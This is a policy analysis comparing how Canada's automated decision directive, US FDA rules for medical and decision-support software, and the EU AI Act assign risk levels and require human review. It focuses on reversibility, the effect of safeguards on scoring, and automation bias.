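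In the same two assessments, taking data from several sources added 4 points. If the assumption above holds, a system would gain as many points for combining two databases as for making irreversible decisions. Reversibility therefore has little influence on which level a system receives, even though it is prominent in the description of every level.

An irreversible harm will often also score highly on other questions, such as those on duration and health. But the impact questions alone can't put a system in Level III. A system with the maximum of 52 points for impact and 8 for the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. It would need about 26 more points from the other four areas to reach Level III.

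Some of those areas do affect the risk of harm. Unrepresentative data makes errors more likely, for example, and a system that holds personal information can leak it. But adding the points means a low score for data can offset a very high score for harm. The cost formula, by contrast, multiplies the chance of an error by the resulting loss.

Missing information also lowers scores, because the Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that doesn't know whether it could reverse a wrong decision would therefore score the decision as reversible, even though uncertainty about a possibly permanent harm is normally a reason for more caution.

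### When safeguards lower the level

The questionnaire has another 41 questions about the department's safeguards, worth up to 77 points. They cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 95 out of 169, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. If its department earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. The system may then make final decisions alone and no longer needs the deputy head's approval. With 61 safeguard points, the department would get no deduction, and a human would have to make every final decision.

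The deduction has this effect for raw scores from 51% to about 59%. For raw scores from 76% to about 89%, it moves a system from Level IV to Level III. A human must still decide, but the system needs one expert reviewer instead of two, and the deputy head, rather than the Treasury Board, can approve it.

There is a good argument for rewarding safeguards. Testing data for bias can make errors rarer, and a quick appeal can make them easier to repair, so a human check adds less. The reward also gives departments a reason to do more than the minimum, and it isn't automatic, since neither of the two employment insurance systems received it.

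However, the deduction doesn't depend on such safeguards. In the employment insurance assessments, departments could earn points for consulting colleagues, logging changes to the model and completing a privacy assessment. These are useful, but they don't make a wrongful refusal much easier to reverse. Departments also earn some points for things the directive already requires, such as a way for people to challenge decisions.

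A department can miss 15 of the 77 points and still receive the deduction. In the employment insurance assessments, letting a human override the system was worth only 2 points. If it is still worth about that much, a department could receive the deduction for a system that no one can override. The deduction could then remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision.

The deduction is therefore flawed in its present form, although the idea behind it is sound. The Secretariat could still let the deduction reduce paperwork requirements such as approvals, but use the raw score to decide whether a human must make the final decision. It could also limit the deduction to safeguards that reduce errors or help repair them.

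### Two employment insurance systems

Published assessments show how departments answer these questions. The first of the two employment insurance systems helped clear a backlog of old claims whose benefits might need recalculating. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine learning model predicted whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program could then close the claims with no predicted change and give priority to the rest.

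The department reported that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. In the worst case, the model would wrongly close a claim that should have received a higher benefit. The department estimated the claimant's loss at a median of $300 and an average of $900, and rated the economic impact as little or none.

It also rated the effects as "reversible" and "brief", explaining that this was a single decision about claims that were no longer active, so it wouldn't affect current or future claims. That is a reason to think an error won't spread, but it leaves unclear how an underpaid claimant would get the money. The system received 27 points and was placed in Level II, which let it act without direct human involvement.

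Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a later model describe a similar system for inactive claims. The employment insurance program had generated about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department again answered "reversible" and "brief", but this time it explained its answer with a passage about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for more important cases, which has nothing to do with reversibility. It repeated the passage to explain why it expected little or no impact on people's rights, and again for their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy.

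"Reversible" may still be the right answer, because the department can pay a claimant what it owes once it finds the error. Officers manually check a random sample of the claims with no predicted change, and they recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. A claimant who doesn't know a recalculation was due has little reason to ask, so the spot checks are important, but the form doesn't state how many claims they cover.

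The later system received 30 points, three more than the earlier one, but was placed in Level I. This is most likely because the department used a newer version of the questionnaire with more points available, so 30 points was a smaller percentage of the maximum. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions, compared with 65 today. Because of the difference in level, the earlier system needed peer review and a public notice, while the later one needed neither, even though it did a very similar job.

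The department also answered some questions differently for the two systems. It told the Secretariat that the first worked in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added 3 points to its score, and that the second did not. It described the first as replacing a human decision and the second as supporting an officer. The systems may have differed in ways that justify these answers, but both belonged to the same program and sorted claims so that officers could skip some of them.

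### Self-scoring and compliance

Departments score their own systems and have an interest in a low level, since it means less work and fewer approvals. The Secretariat relies partly on peer review to check their answers. In its guide to peer review, it asks the experts to examine the impact assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025).

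Peer review starts at Level II, so a department that scores its system too low may place it at Level I, where no expert has to check the score. Publication lets outsiders spot mistakes, as the repeated passage in the employment insurance assessment shows, but this safeguard works only if someone reads the form and the department responds.

Some departments may not be publishing their assessments. Mabkhout counts 32 on the government's open data portal, while the federal AI register lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. This comparison overstates the gap, because the register includes systems still under consideration and many that the directive doesn't cover. Mabkhout still concludes that the directive has had a fairly limited effect so far. Mabkhout doesn't divide the 32 assessments by impact level, so the count doesn't show how many systems need a human to make the final decision.

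Enforcement is mostly internal. The Treasury Board could withhold money from a department that ignores the directive, which Mabkhout considers a powerful means of enforcement. But the directive gives the people affected no specific remedy if a department breaks it. Mabkhout expects that if anyone were held to account, it would be only the responsible assistant deputy minister.

Mabkhout also criticises the directive for not addressing automation bias. An officer who accepts every recommendation unread still meets the requirement for a human decision. The Secretariat's 2024 draft proposed that people at these levels review the system's recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". That wording describes the task better, though a department would still need to check whether its officers were doing it.

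The government has accepted some of the criticism about compliance. After an earlier review, it planned to check whether departments followed the transparency rules through its existing assessments of their management, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. People the Secretariat consulted for the fourth review agreed that departments needed to be more accountable, but some argued that publishing a summary of compliance reports wouldn't make departments comply. The Secretariat promised guidance on reporting instead.

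Canada's chief information officer is responsible for the assessment tool but has no authority to monitor compliance. That task belongs to the deputy head of each department, so deputy heads check their own departments, including the Level III systems they approved themselves.

Several participants asked for an independent body to oversee automated decisions. The Secretariat made no change in the fourth review and said it would consider the idea in a broader policy update. It also postponed an evaluation of how the questionnaire is scored.

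## Medical software in the United States

American law divides the checking of medical software between the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and clinicians. The FDA examines some products before they go on sale. It doesn't examine others, because a doctor or nurse can check their advice on each patient. A few products make decisions without a clinician, and for those the evidence gathered beforehand matters most.

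### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), which regulators call N12, covers software that does a medical job without being part of a physical device, such as a phone app that calculates a drug dose. N12 sorts this software by the patient's situation and by the role that the software's output plays in the decision.

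A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if good care prevents irreversible harm or needless procedures such as biopsies, but a delay of a few hours rarely matters. It is non-serious if accuracy is still important but isn't needed to prevent irreversible harm.

Software used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon. Software that drives care guides the next test or treatment, for example by flagging early signs of a disease. Software that informs care lists options or gathers information but does not lead to immediate action.

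| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients. It includes software that reads brain scans to tell whether a stroke was caused by a clot or by bleeding, because the answer determines whether doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug. An app that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose drives care in a serious situation, so it is in Category II. A program that stores blood pressure readings for a doctor to look at later is in Category I.

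Software that decides by itself whether a mole is malignant is in Category IV, while software that photographs the mole and tracks its growth to supplement the doctor's other information is in Category III. A missed cancer is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second the doctor has other evidence that might reveal the mistake.

The rows also reflect whether anyone is likely to notice an error. IMDRF assumes that users in a serious situation usually have time to spot a bad recommendation, but it treats a serious situation as critical if patients use the software without professional support.

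A product meant for several conditions takes the category of the most serious one. This avoids a fault in Canada's questionnaire, where a low score for data can offset a high score for harm. But the matrix has only two factors, and it puts a list of options for a dying patient in the same category as a diagnosis of a minor complaint. Risk matrices also have mathematical faults that changing the categories can't fix.

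### What the 2025 document adds

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, supplements the matrix without adding categories and extends to software inside physical devices. It lists what a developer should describe before anyone assigns a category, including who will use the software, whether they will have time to review its output, how well they can understand its reasoning, and whether the software changes itself after sale.

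N81 also distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, which N12 mostly left out.

| Degree of autonomy | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing, since the output affects care directly |
| Conditionally independent | Reviews some outputs, while the rest take effect without review |
| Supervised | Watches and can stop the software, but doesn't approve each output |
| Non-autonomous | Considers the output and then decides |

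A person monitors supervised software as it runs, while non-autonomous software needs a person's decision before anything happens. Conditional independence is easy to mistake for full review. In an IMDRF example, software searches health records for patients with prediabetes, an early warning of diabetes, and shows clinicians only those above a certain score. Clinicians can correct false alarms but never see the cases the software misses. IMDRF considers the danger fairly low because prediabetes isn't urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it.

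Experts don't agree on how to estimate the chance that software will fail. IMDRF therefore suggests setting that chance to 1 and asking how likely a failure is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. In the cost formula, this sets p to its maximum, so the category depends mainly on L. This prevents a developer from getting a low category by overestimating the software's reliability.

IMDRF also advises developers to categorise a product's risk before they count any safeguards. A dangerous product with excellent safeguards therefore stays in the dangerous category, and the safeguards count later, when someone judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Canada, by contrast, deducts 15% from the score of a system with enough safeguards.

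### FDA's device classes

The matrix has no legal force in the United States. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act instead puts medical devices, including software, into three classes.

| Class | What the law generally demands before sale |
|---|---|
| I, low risk | Basic controls such as registration, proper labelling and sound manufacturing; most products need no FDA review |
| II, moderate risk | The basic controls, any special controls for that type of product, and usually a submission showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
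| III, high risk | FDA's approval, based on scientific evidence that the product is safe and effective |

A new type of product has no comparable product already on the market. If its risk is low or moderate, the developer can use a route called De Novo, in which FDA reviews the evidence and puts the product in Class I or II. Developers of later products can then compare theirs with it.

The categories in the IMDRF matrix don't correspond to the classes in law. Category III, for example, doesn't mean Class III, and IMDRF warns that its framework isn't a regulatory classification. FDA has nevertheless promoted the matrix as a way of thinking about risk, and its *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces all nine cells.

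In January 2026, FDA withdrew a different document with IMDRF origins, its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The guidance had adopted international principles about when a product's risk calls for clinical evidence, and what kind. *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (McCarty, 2026) links the withdrawal to the agency's recent relaxation of rules for digital health products.

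The withdrawal had little legal effect. When FDA announced the guidance in the Federal Register (2017), the government's official journal, it said the document didn't change what it expected of companies or give recommendations for specific regulatory situations. Like other FDA guidance, the document wasn't binding. Companies therefore lost a statement of principles, but their duties to produce evidence stayed the same. FDA's later guidance on decision-support software still refers readers to IMDRF's own clinical evaluation document and to the matrix.

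### When decision support escapes device rules

Many programs that advise clinicians aren't legally medical devices. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. To qualify, a program must meet all four criteria explained in the January 29, 2026 version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

| Criterion | What it requires | A program that fails |
|---|---|---|
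| Inputs | It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from sensors | One that looks for tumours in a CT scan |
| Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | One that bases a diagnosis on information nobody can trace to an accepted source |
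| Recommendations | It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it | An app that tells patients how much insulin to take |
| Independent review | It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection |

Under the inputs criterion, small differences in the data can affect whether software is a device. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a wearable glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. FDA justifies the criterion partly on the grounds that it has long regulated products that analyse images and signals.

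None of the four criteria is directly based on how much harm an error would do. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can be exempt, while one that counts white blood cells in a microscope image can't. The Act accounts for severity mainly through exceptions. Software that meets the legal definition of a Class III device stays regulated, and the health secretary can bring other software back under the rules after finding it reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

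FDA once planned to give stakes a larger role. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes an earlier proposal based on the two factors in IMDRF's matrix. Under that proposal, the agency would have chosen not to regulate some software that informed care in non-serious situations, even if the software was legally a device. The final guidance dropped this approach.

The January 2026 revision mostly relaxed the recommendations criterion. FDA still considers software to fail this criterion if it gives one specific diagnosis or treatment. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Such software is still legally a device, but its developer can sell it much as if it were exempt.

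### What independent review demands

A clinician can't check advice without knowing where it came from. The FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also point out anything missing or unusual in each patient's data. Developers should put the most useful information first, since a clinician is unlikely to read 50 pages of documentation.

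Two of FDA's examples are nearly identical programs, one for cancer and one for depression. Each searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved treatments by the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer program supplies the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression program does none of this, so it is a device, while the cancer program is exempt. The exemption depends on whether the clinician can check the advice, even though a poor choice of chemotherapy may well do more harm than a poor choice of antidepressant.

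The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion, because an explanation is of little use to someone who has no time to read it. It adds that automation bias grows under time pressure, when users can't properly consider other information. A clinician may then follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

FDA can treat the same calculation differently depending on its use. It does not enforce its rules on a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it regulates a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. FDA also does not enforce its rules on software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain, but it does if the software is for back pain after an accident.

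Urgent decisions often risk irreversible harm, so this test partly brings stakes back into consideration. A doctor who gives a clot-dissolving drug to a patient with bleeding in the brain can't take it back an hour later. But urgency is an imperfect substitute because slow decisions can also be irreversible, as when a surgeon has weeks to plan an operation that nobody can undo.

It is also unclear where "time-critical" begins. At the town hall recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras said that software predicting harm within 24 hours is not necessarily time-critical. Use in acute care doesn't determine whether software is time-critical either. One of FDA's written examples of time-critical software predicts whether a heart failure patient will need hospital treatment, but FDA doesn't state how far ahead the software predicts.

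Regulators can disagree even about a familiar product. IMDRF says the condition that the insulin calculator helps treat isn't normally time-critical. FDA describes a calculator in almost the same words but concludes that it supports time-critical decisions. Both views are defensible, since diabetes develops over years but a wrong dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours. FDA would regulate this calculator either way because it advises patients, but for a tool that advises doctors, whether FDA considers the decisions time-critical could determine whether anyone examines the tool before sale.

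### The clinician in place of the regulator

If a program meets all four criteria, the clinician's review replaces FDA's. The two reviews affect different terms in the cost formula. A regulator can lower p, the chance of an error, by requiring evidence of accuracy and keeping poor products off the market, whereas a clinician doesn't change p but catches a share c of the errors.

The FDA doesn't verify an exempt program's error rate before sale, and usually nobody has to measure how often clinicians catch its errors. The agency notes that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information they receive. It has no specific recommendations for such tests, though Deoras said it may ask for results if it doubts that a program qualifies for the exemption.

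Software for urgent decisions needs a regulator because clinicians have no time to check its advice, so the remaining protection is to make it more accurate before anyone uses it. This reasoning is sound for urgent uses but less convincing for the rest, where clinicians have time to check the advice but may not do so.

The main criticism of the exemption is that clinicians may defer to the software, and in experiments wrong AI advice has led clinicians to make mistakes. The legal test is based on what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do, so a program can pass by providing the right studies and warnings even if busy doctors accept its first suggestion without opening that material.

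Some errors are also invisible to a clinician who reads everything. A doctor can see that a recommendation ignores a patient's allergy, but is unlikely to discover that a program gives slightly worse advice to older patients, since that shows only across hundreds of cases. The FDA asks developers to disclose how their software performed in different patient groups, which helps only if they tested it in those groups.

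The new policy on single recommendations increases the reliance on clinicians. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the changes to this criterion substantive but a bit confusing. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from, and FDA gives no method for showing that only one is appropriate. A developer can easily be too confident that only one is, and a doctor who sees a single recommendation has less reason to think of alternatives.

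There is still a good case for the exemption. Much of the software it covers works like a reference book, matching a patient to a published guideline or warning that two drugs interact. Delaying a drug-interaction warning for a long review could lead to injuries that the warning would have prevented. The clinician also has information that the software lacks, such as what the patient just said.

The exemption also rewards openness, because developers must explain their software's methods and evidence to avoid device regulation. It doesn't remove every outside check. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that liability for malfunctions and misread results remains an issue whether or not FDA reviews a product. A lawsuit comes after the injury, but the prospect of one gives developers a reason to be careful.

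The single-recommendation policy also has a sensible purpose. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that offered one answer instead of a list failed the criterion. When only one treatment is suitable, a program can offer a list only by adding unsuitable ones, which makes the advice worse.

Lawyers disagree about how far the 2026 revision goes. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls it part of a significant shift and reports that FDA removed automation and time pressure from its discussion of the recommendations criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision is not a fundamental deregulation. Covington's view fits better on time pressure, because FDA still considers it, along with automation, when applying the independent-review criterion.

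FDA could keep the exemption and test the assumption behind it, that clinicians can catch a program's wrong recommendations. Before selling a program for high-stakes decisions, a developer could show clinicians realistic cases, some with deliberately wrong recommendations, and count how many of the errors they catch. This would cost much less than a clinical trial.

### Diagnosis without a clinician

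When no clinician checks the result, a regulator has to know how often the software is wrong. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA reviewed it through the De Novo route and classified it as Class II.

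Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software looks for retinopathy that is more than mild. If it finds any, the patient goes to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient comes back for another test in 12 months.

The developer tested the system on 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at 10 primary care sites in the United States. The staff who took the photographs had no prior experience and received about four hours of training, so the trial resembled how doctors' offices would use the product. Specialists at an independent reading centre assessed each patient's eyes from more detailed images than the software received.

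Complete results were available for 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Abràmoff and colleagues, who published the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018, reported slightly different figures of 87.2% and 90.7%. By both sets of figures, the software exceeded the targets set before the trial, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

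The number of errors these rates produce in a clinic depends on how common the disease is. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and send about 95 healthy people to a specialist.

The specialist examines everyone with a positive result and can correct a false positive in one appointment, but nobody examines the 13 people with a false negative. They rely on the next yearly test, which often comes in time because retinopathy usually develops slowly. However, that test may miss the disease in the same eye for the same reason, and any vision loss may be permanent.

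The eye test IDx-DR may have stronger evidence behind it than an exempt program that has a doctor review every recommendation. FDA saw a measured error rate for IDx-DR, but an exempt program can be sold without FDA seeing its error rate or anyone measuring how well doctors catch its mistakes.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a different way to remove the clinician, in which human review decreases as the software completes more cases. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules so that a company can try out a product. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions.

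Under the terms reported at the launch, the software can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but not painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder, or injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software can issue renewals in that class without a physician's prior approval, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

Reviewing the first 250 renewals is a reasonable way to introduce an autonomous system, because the reviews produce evidence as well as protecting patients. But 250 cases may be too few to reveal rare errors. If the software makes a harmful mistake in 1% of renewals, there is about an 8% chance that the first 250 will contain none. If it makes one in 500 renewals, that chance is about 61%, and the next 10,000 renewals would include around 20 harmful mistakes.

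These figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, software with a 1% error rate has about a 29% chance of getting through 250 reviews without anyone spotting a problem, and its errors could then continue to affect patients long after the reviews end.

Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its software's treatment plans agreed with physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is encouraging, but the plans disagreed in four cases, and planning urgent care treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A plan can also match a physician's and still be wrong. The case for less review depends on the pilot's own record in each class, including how many renewals physicians corrected and how many patients were harmed.

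The number of reviews is the same for every class of drug, although a mistaken renewal does much more harm with some drugs than with others. Utah could require more reviews for the riskier classes. Physicians could also keep checking a random sample of renewals after the first 250, which would show whether the error rate was rising.

Federal rules still apply to software that a state permits, because a state can relax only its own rules. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients instead of clinicians as a device, so the exemption for decision support wouldn't cover a program that deals with patients directly.

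Software also changes after testing. N81 calls for developers to describe who controls updates and where they apply, which matters especially when past performance is the reason for reducing review. If Doctronic replaced the underlying model after physicians had checked 250 renewals, those checks would cover only the old version, and Utah would have good reason to restart the count.

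## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It covers most of the economy and the public sector, but not systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For example, a company that sells software for sorting CVs is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

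### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, sets out four levels.

| Level | Examples | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools | Nobody may sell or use AI for this | February 2025 for most bans |
| High | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, credit scoring | Risk management, testing, records and human oversight, among other things | December 2027 or August 2028 |
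| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to learn that they are dealing with AI or with content it made | August 2026 |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters | No safeguards specific to the system | Not applicable |

The levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to software. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots.

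The Act bans nine practices. The newest ban, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026.

Human involvement can determine whether a practice is legal. Police may not use AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, but they may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

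The Act also generally bans police from using real-time facial recognition or similar methods to identify people in public places. Exceptions include finding missing people, preventing imminent threats to life, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start at once and request approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Deleting a match doesn't undo an arrest that followed from it, so the emergency procedure protects people less than approval in advance.

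### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk category. The first applies to products that are covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I and must pass an assessment by an outside body. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, lifts and toys.

The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. If a system's intended use is on the list, the provider starts by assuming that the system is high-risk.

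The Act's list of high-risk uses is simpler than Canada's questionnaire, but it is coarse. It includes credit scoring whether the loan is for €300 or €300,000, and it treats screening applicants for a summer job the same as screening them for a permanent one.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act without making decisions itself. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), recruitment software can fall into the category even if it only supports a human recruiter. In the United States, by contrast, medical software can be exempt from device regulation if a clinician is able to review its advice.

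### The exception for supporting tasks

Human involvement still matters under Article 6(3), which removes an Annex III system from the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. Meeting any one of the article's four conditions can qualify a system. The examples come from the *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which the law firm CMS wrote and Microsoft promoted.

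| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Putting CVs into a searchable database |
| It improves work that a person has already completed | Correcting the language of a person's draft |
| It detects patterns in past decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Flagging unusual lending decisions for a reviewer |
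| It prepares for an assessment | Sorting applications before a person evaluates them |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work. This makes the last example doubtful, because sorting applications by the applicant's suitability is profiling, though sorting them by date of arrival isn't.

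The profiling rule closes a large gap. If software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 380, even though the recruiter makes every hiring decision.

Wilson Sonsini says that a system qualifies if one of the four conditions applies, while CMS says that it must also pose no significant risk. The difference matters for a program that copies dates from asylum applications into a database. Copying a date is a narrow procedural task, but a wrong date could make a true account look false and lead officials to refuse asylum. The wording of the article supports Wilson Sonsini's reading, but CMS's reading fits the article's purpose better.

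The provider judges whether the exception applies. It must document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into use, and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, but the provider doesn't need their approval. As in Canada, the organisation that classifies the system has an interest in a low classification.

The European Commission tried to limit the exception in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19. The draft calls for a narrow reading of the four conditions, according to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. Under the draft, a provider also can't split a system into small procedural parts and exempt each one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The same rule applies to AI agents.

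### Where reversibility appears

The Act addresses reversibility most explicitly in Article 7, which lets the Commission change the Annex III list. The Commission may add a use within the eight areas if it poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. It must consider eleven criteria, including how easily an outcome can be reversed, how many people a harm could affect, whether they can opt out, and whether a human can override the system.

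Another criterion is how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome, given the available technical solutions. Under the Act, however, an outcome that harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

Suppose an agency's software wrongly refuses a family housing benefit, and the agency pays the full amount four months later. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a right to social and housing assistance. If the refusal adversely affected that right, the Commission must treat the outcome as not easily reversible, despite the repayment. Public benefits are already on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the same reasoning would apply when the Commission considers adding a new use.

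A clear advantage of the EU rule is that it prevents officials from describing a wrongful refusal as easily reversible merely because the agency can pay later. Canada's employment department described refusals this way in its assessments. But a late payment doesn't necessarily restore what a family lost while waiting, as the Eldridges found when they lost their home.

However, under this rule, the reversibility criterion does little to distinguish between harms. The Commission's test concerns only harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the law counts every such harm as hard to reverse. A benefit paid four months late and a wrongful deportation therefore rate the same on reversibility, and the Commission has to distinguish them by other criteria, such as the intensity of the harm.

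The Commission can also consider whether the law already offers effective redress. A quick appeal that restores a lost benefit could lower the assessed risk. The right to sue for damages doesn't count, which is sensible because compensation often comes years later and many people can't afford a lawsuit.

These criteria guide the Commission when it adds or removes a use, but they don't adjust the safeguards for individual decisions within a listed use. The Act's general definition of risk combines only the probability and severity of harm, so a provider who follows it closely could overlook reversibility.

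Other articles mention reversibility for narrower purposes. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a "serious incident" only if it is serious and irreversible, unless it also causes another listed harm, such as a death. A power cut that injures nobody and ends after six hours might not qualify. Article 60, which governs tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Reversibility is therefore a condition of testing, which arguably gives trial participants clearer protection than people affected by the finished product have.

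### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It calls for oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that requires confirmation, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a daily check of a sample of decisions.

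The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

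Article 14 requires that overseers be able to do these things, but it doesn't generally require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect, whereas Canada does for its two highest levels. A provider can choose prior approval, live supervision, after-the-fact review or a combination, as long as the oversight is commensurate with the risk. Experiments on human reviewers address the separate question of whether people notice errors under these arrangements.

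A stop button helps when a robot arm is about to hit someone, but not after a rejection letter has arrived. Reversing an output also does little if its effects are permanent. "Commensurate" is therefore best read as requiring prior approval or a technical limit for grave and irreversible decisions. The article doesn't state this, and a provider could argue that close supervision is enough.

Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Human oversight under Article 14 is also meant particularly for risks that persist after the Act's other requirements are applied. This order matches the cost formula, in which a backup can make a reviewer unnecessary.

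### Two people for one identification

Article 14 contains one much more specific rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. For example, if a stadium uses facial recognition to find banned supporters, two employees must confirm a match before security turns the person away.

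How much the second person helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 20 of them. If their mistakes are independent, about four false matches get past both. If the same lookalikes fool them both, all 20 do. The law requires separate checks, which helps stop one person from copying the other, but both may still make the same mistake if they are comparing the same blurred photograph.

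The rule has a broad exception. It doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to detention or deportation, so the exception can remove the second check where the stakes are highest. Some flexibility may be reasonable, since a border post may have only one officer on duty at night, but a second officer could confirm the match from another location.

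### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, because even a well-designed override is useless if the employee has no authority to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The article sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per person.

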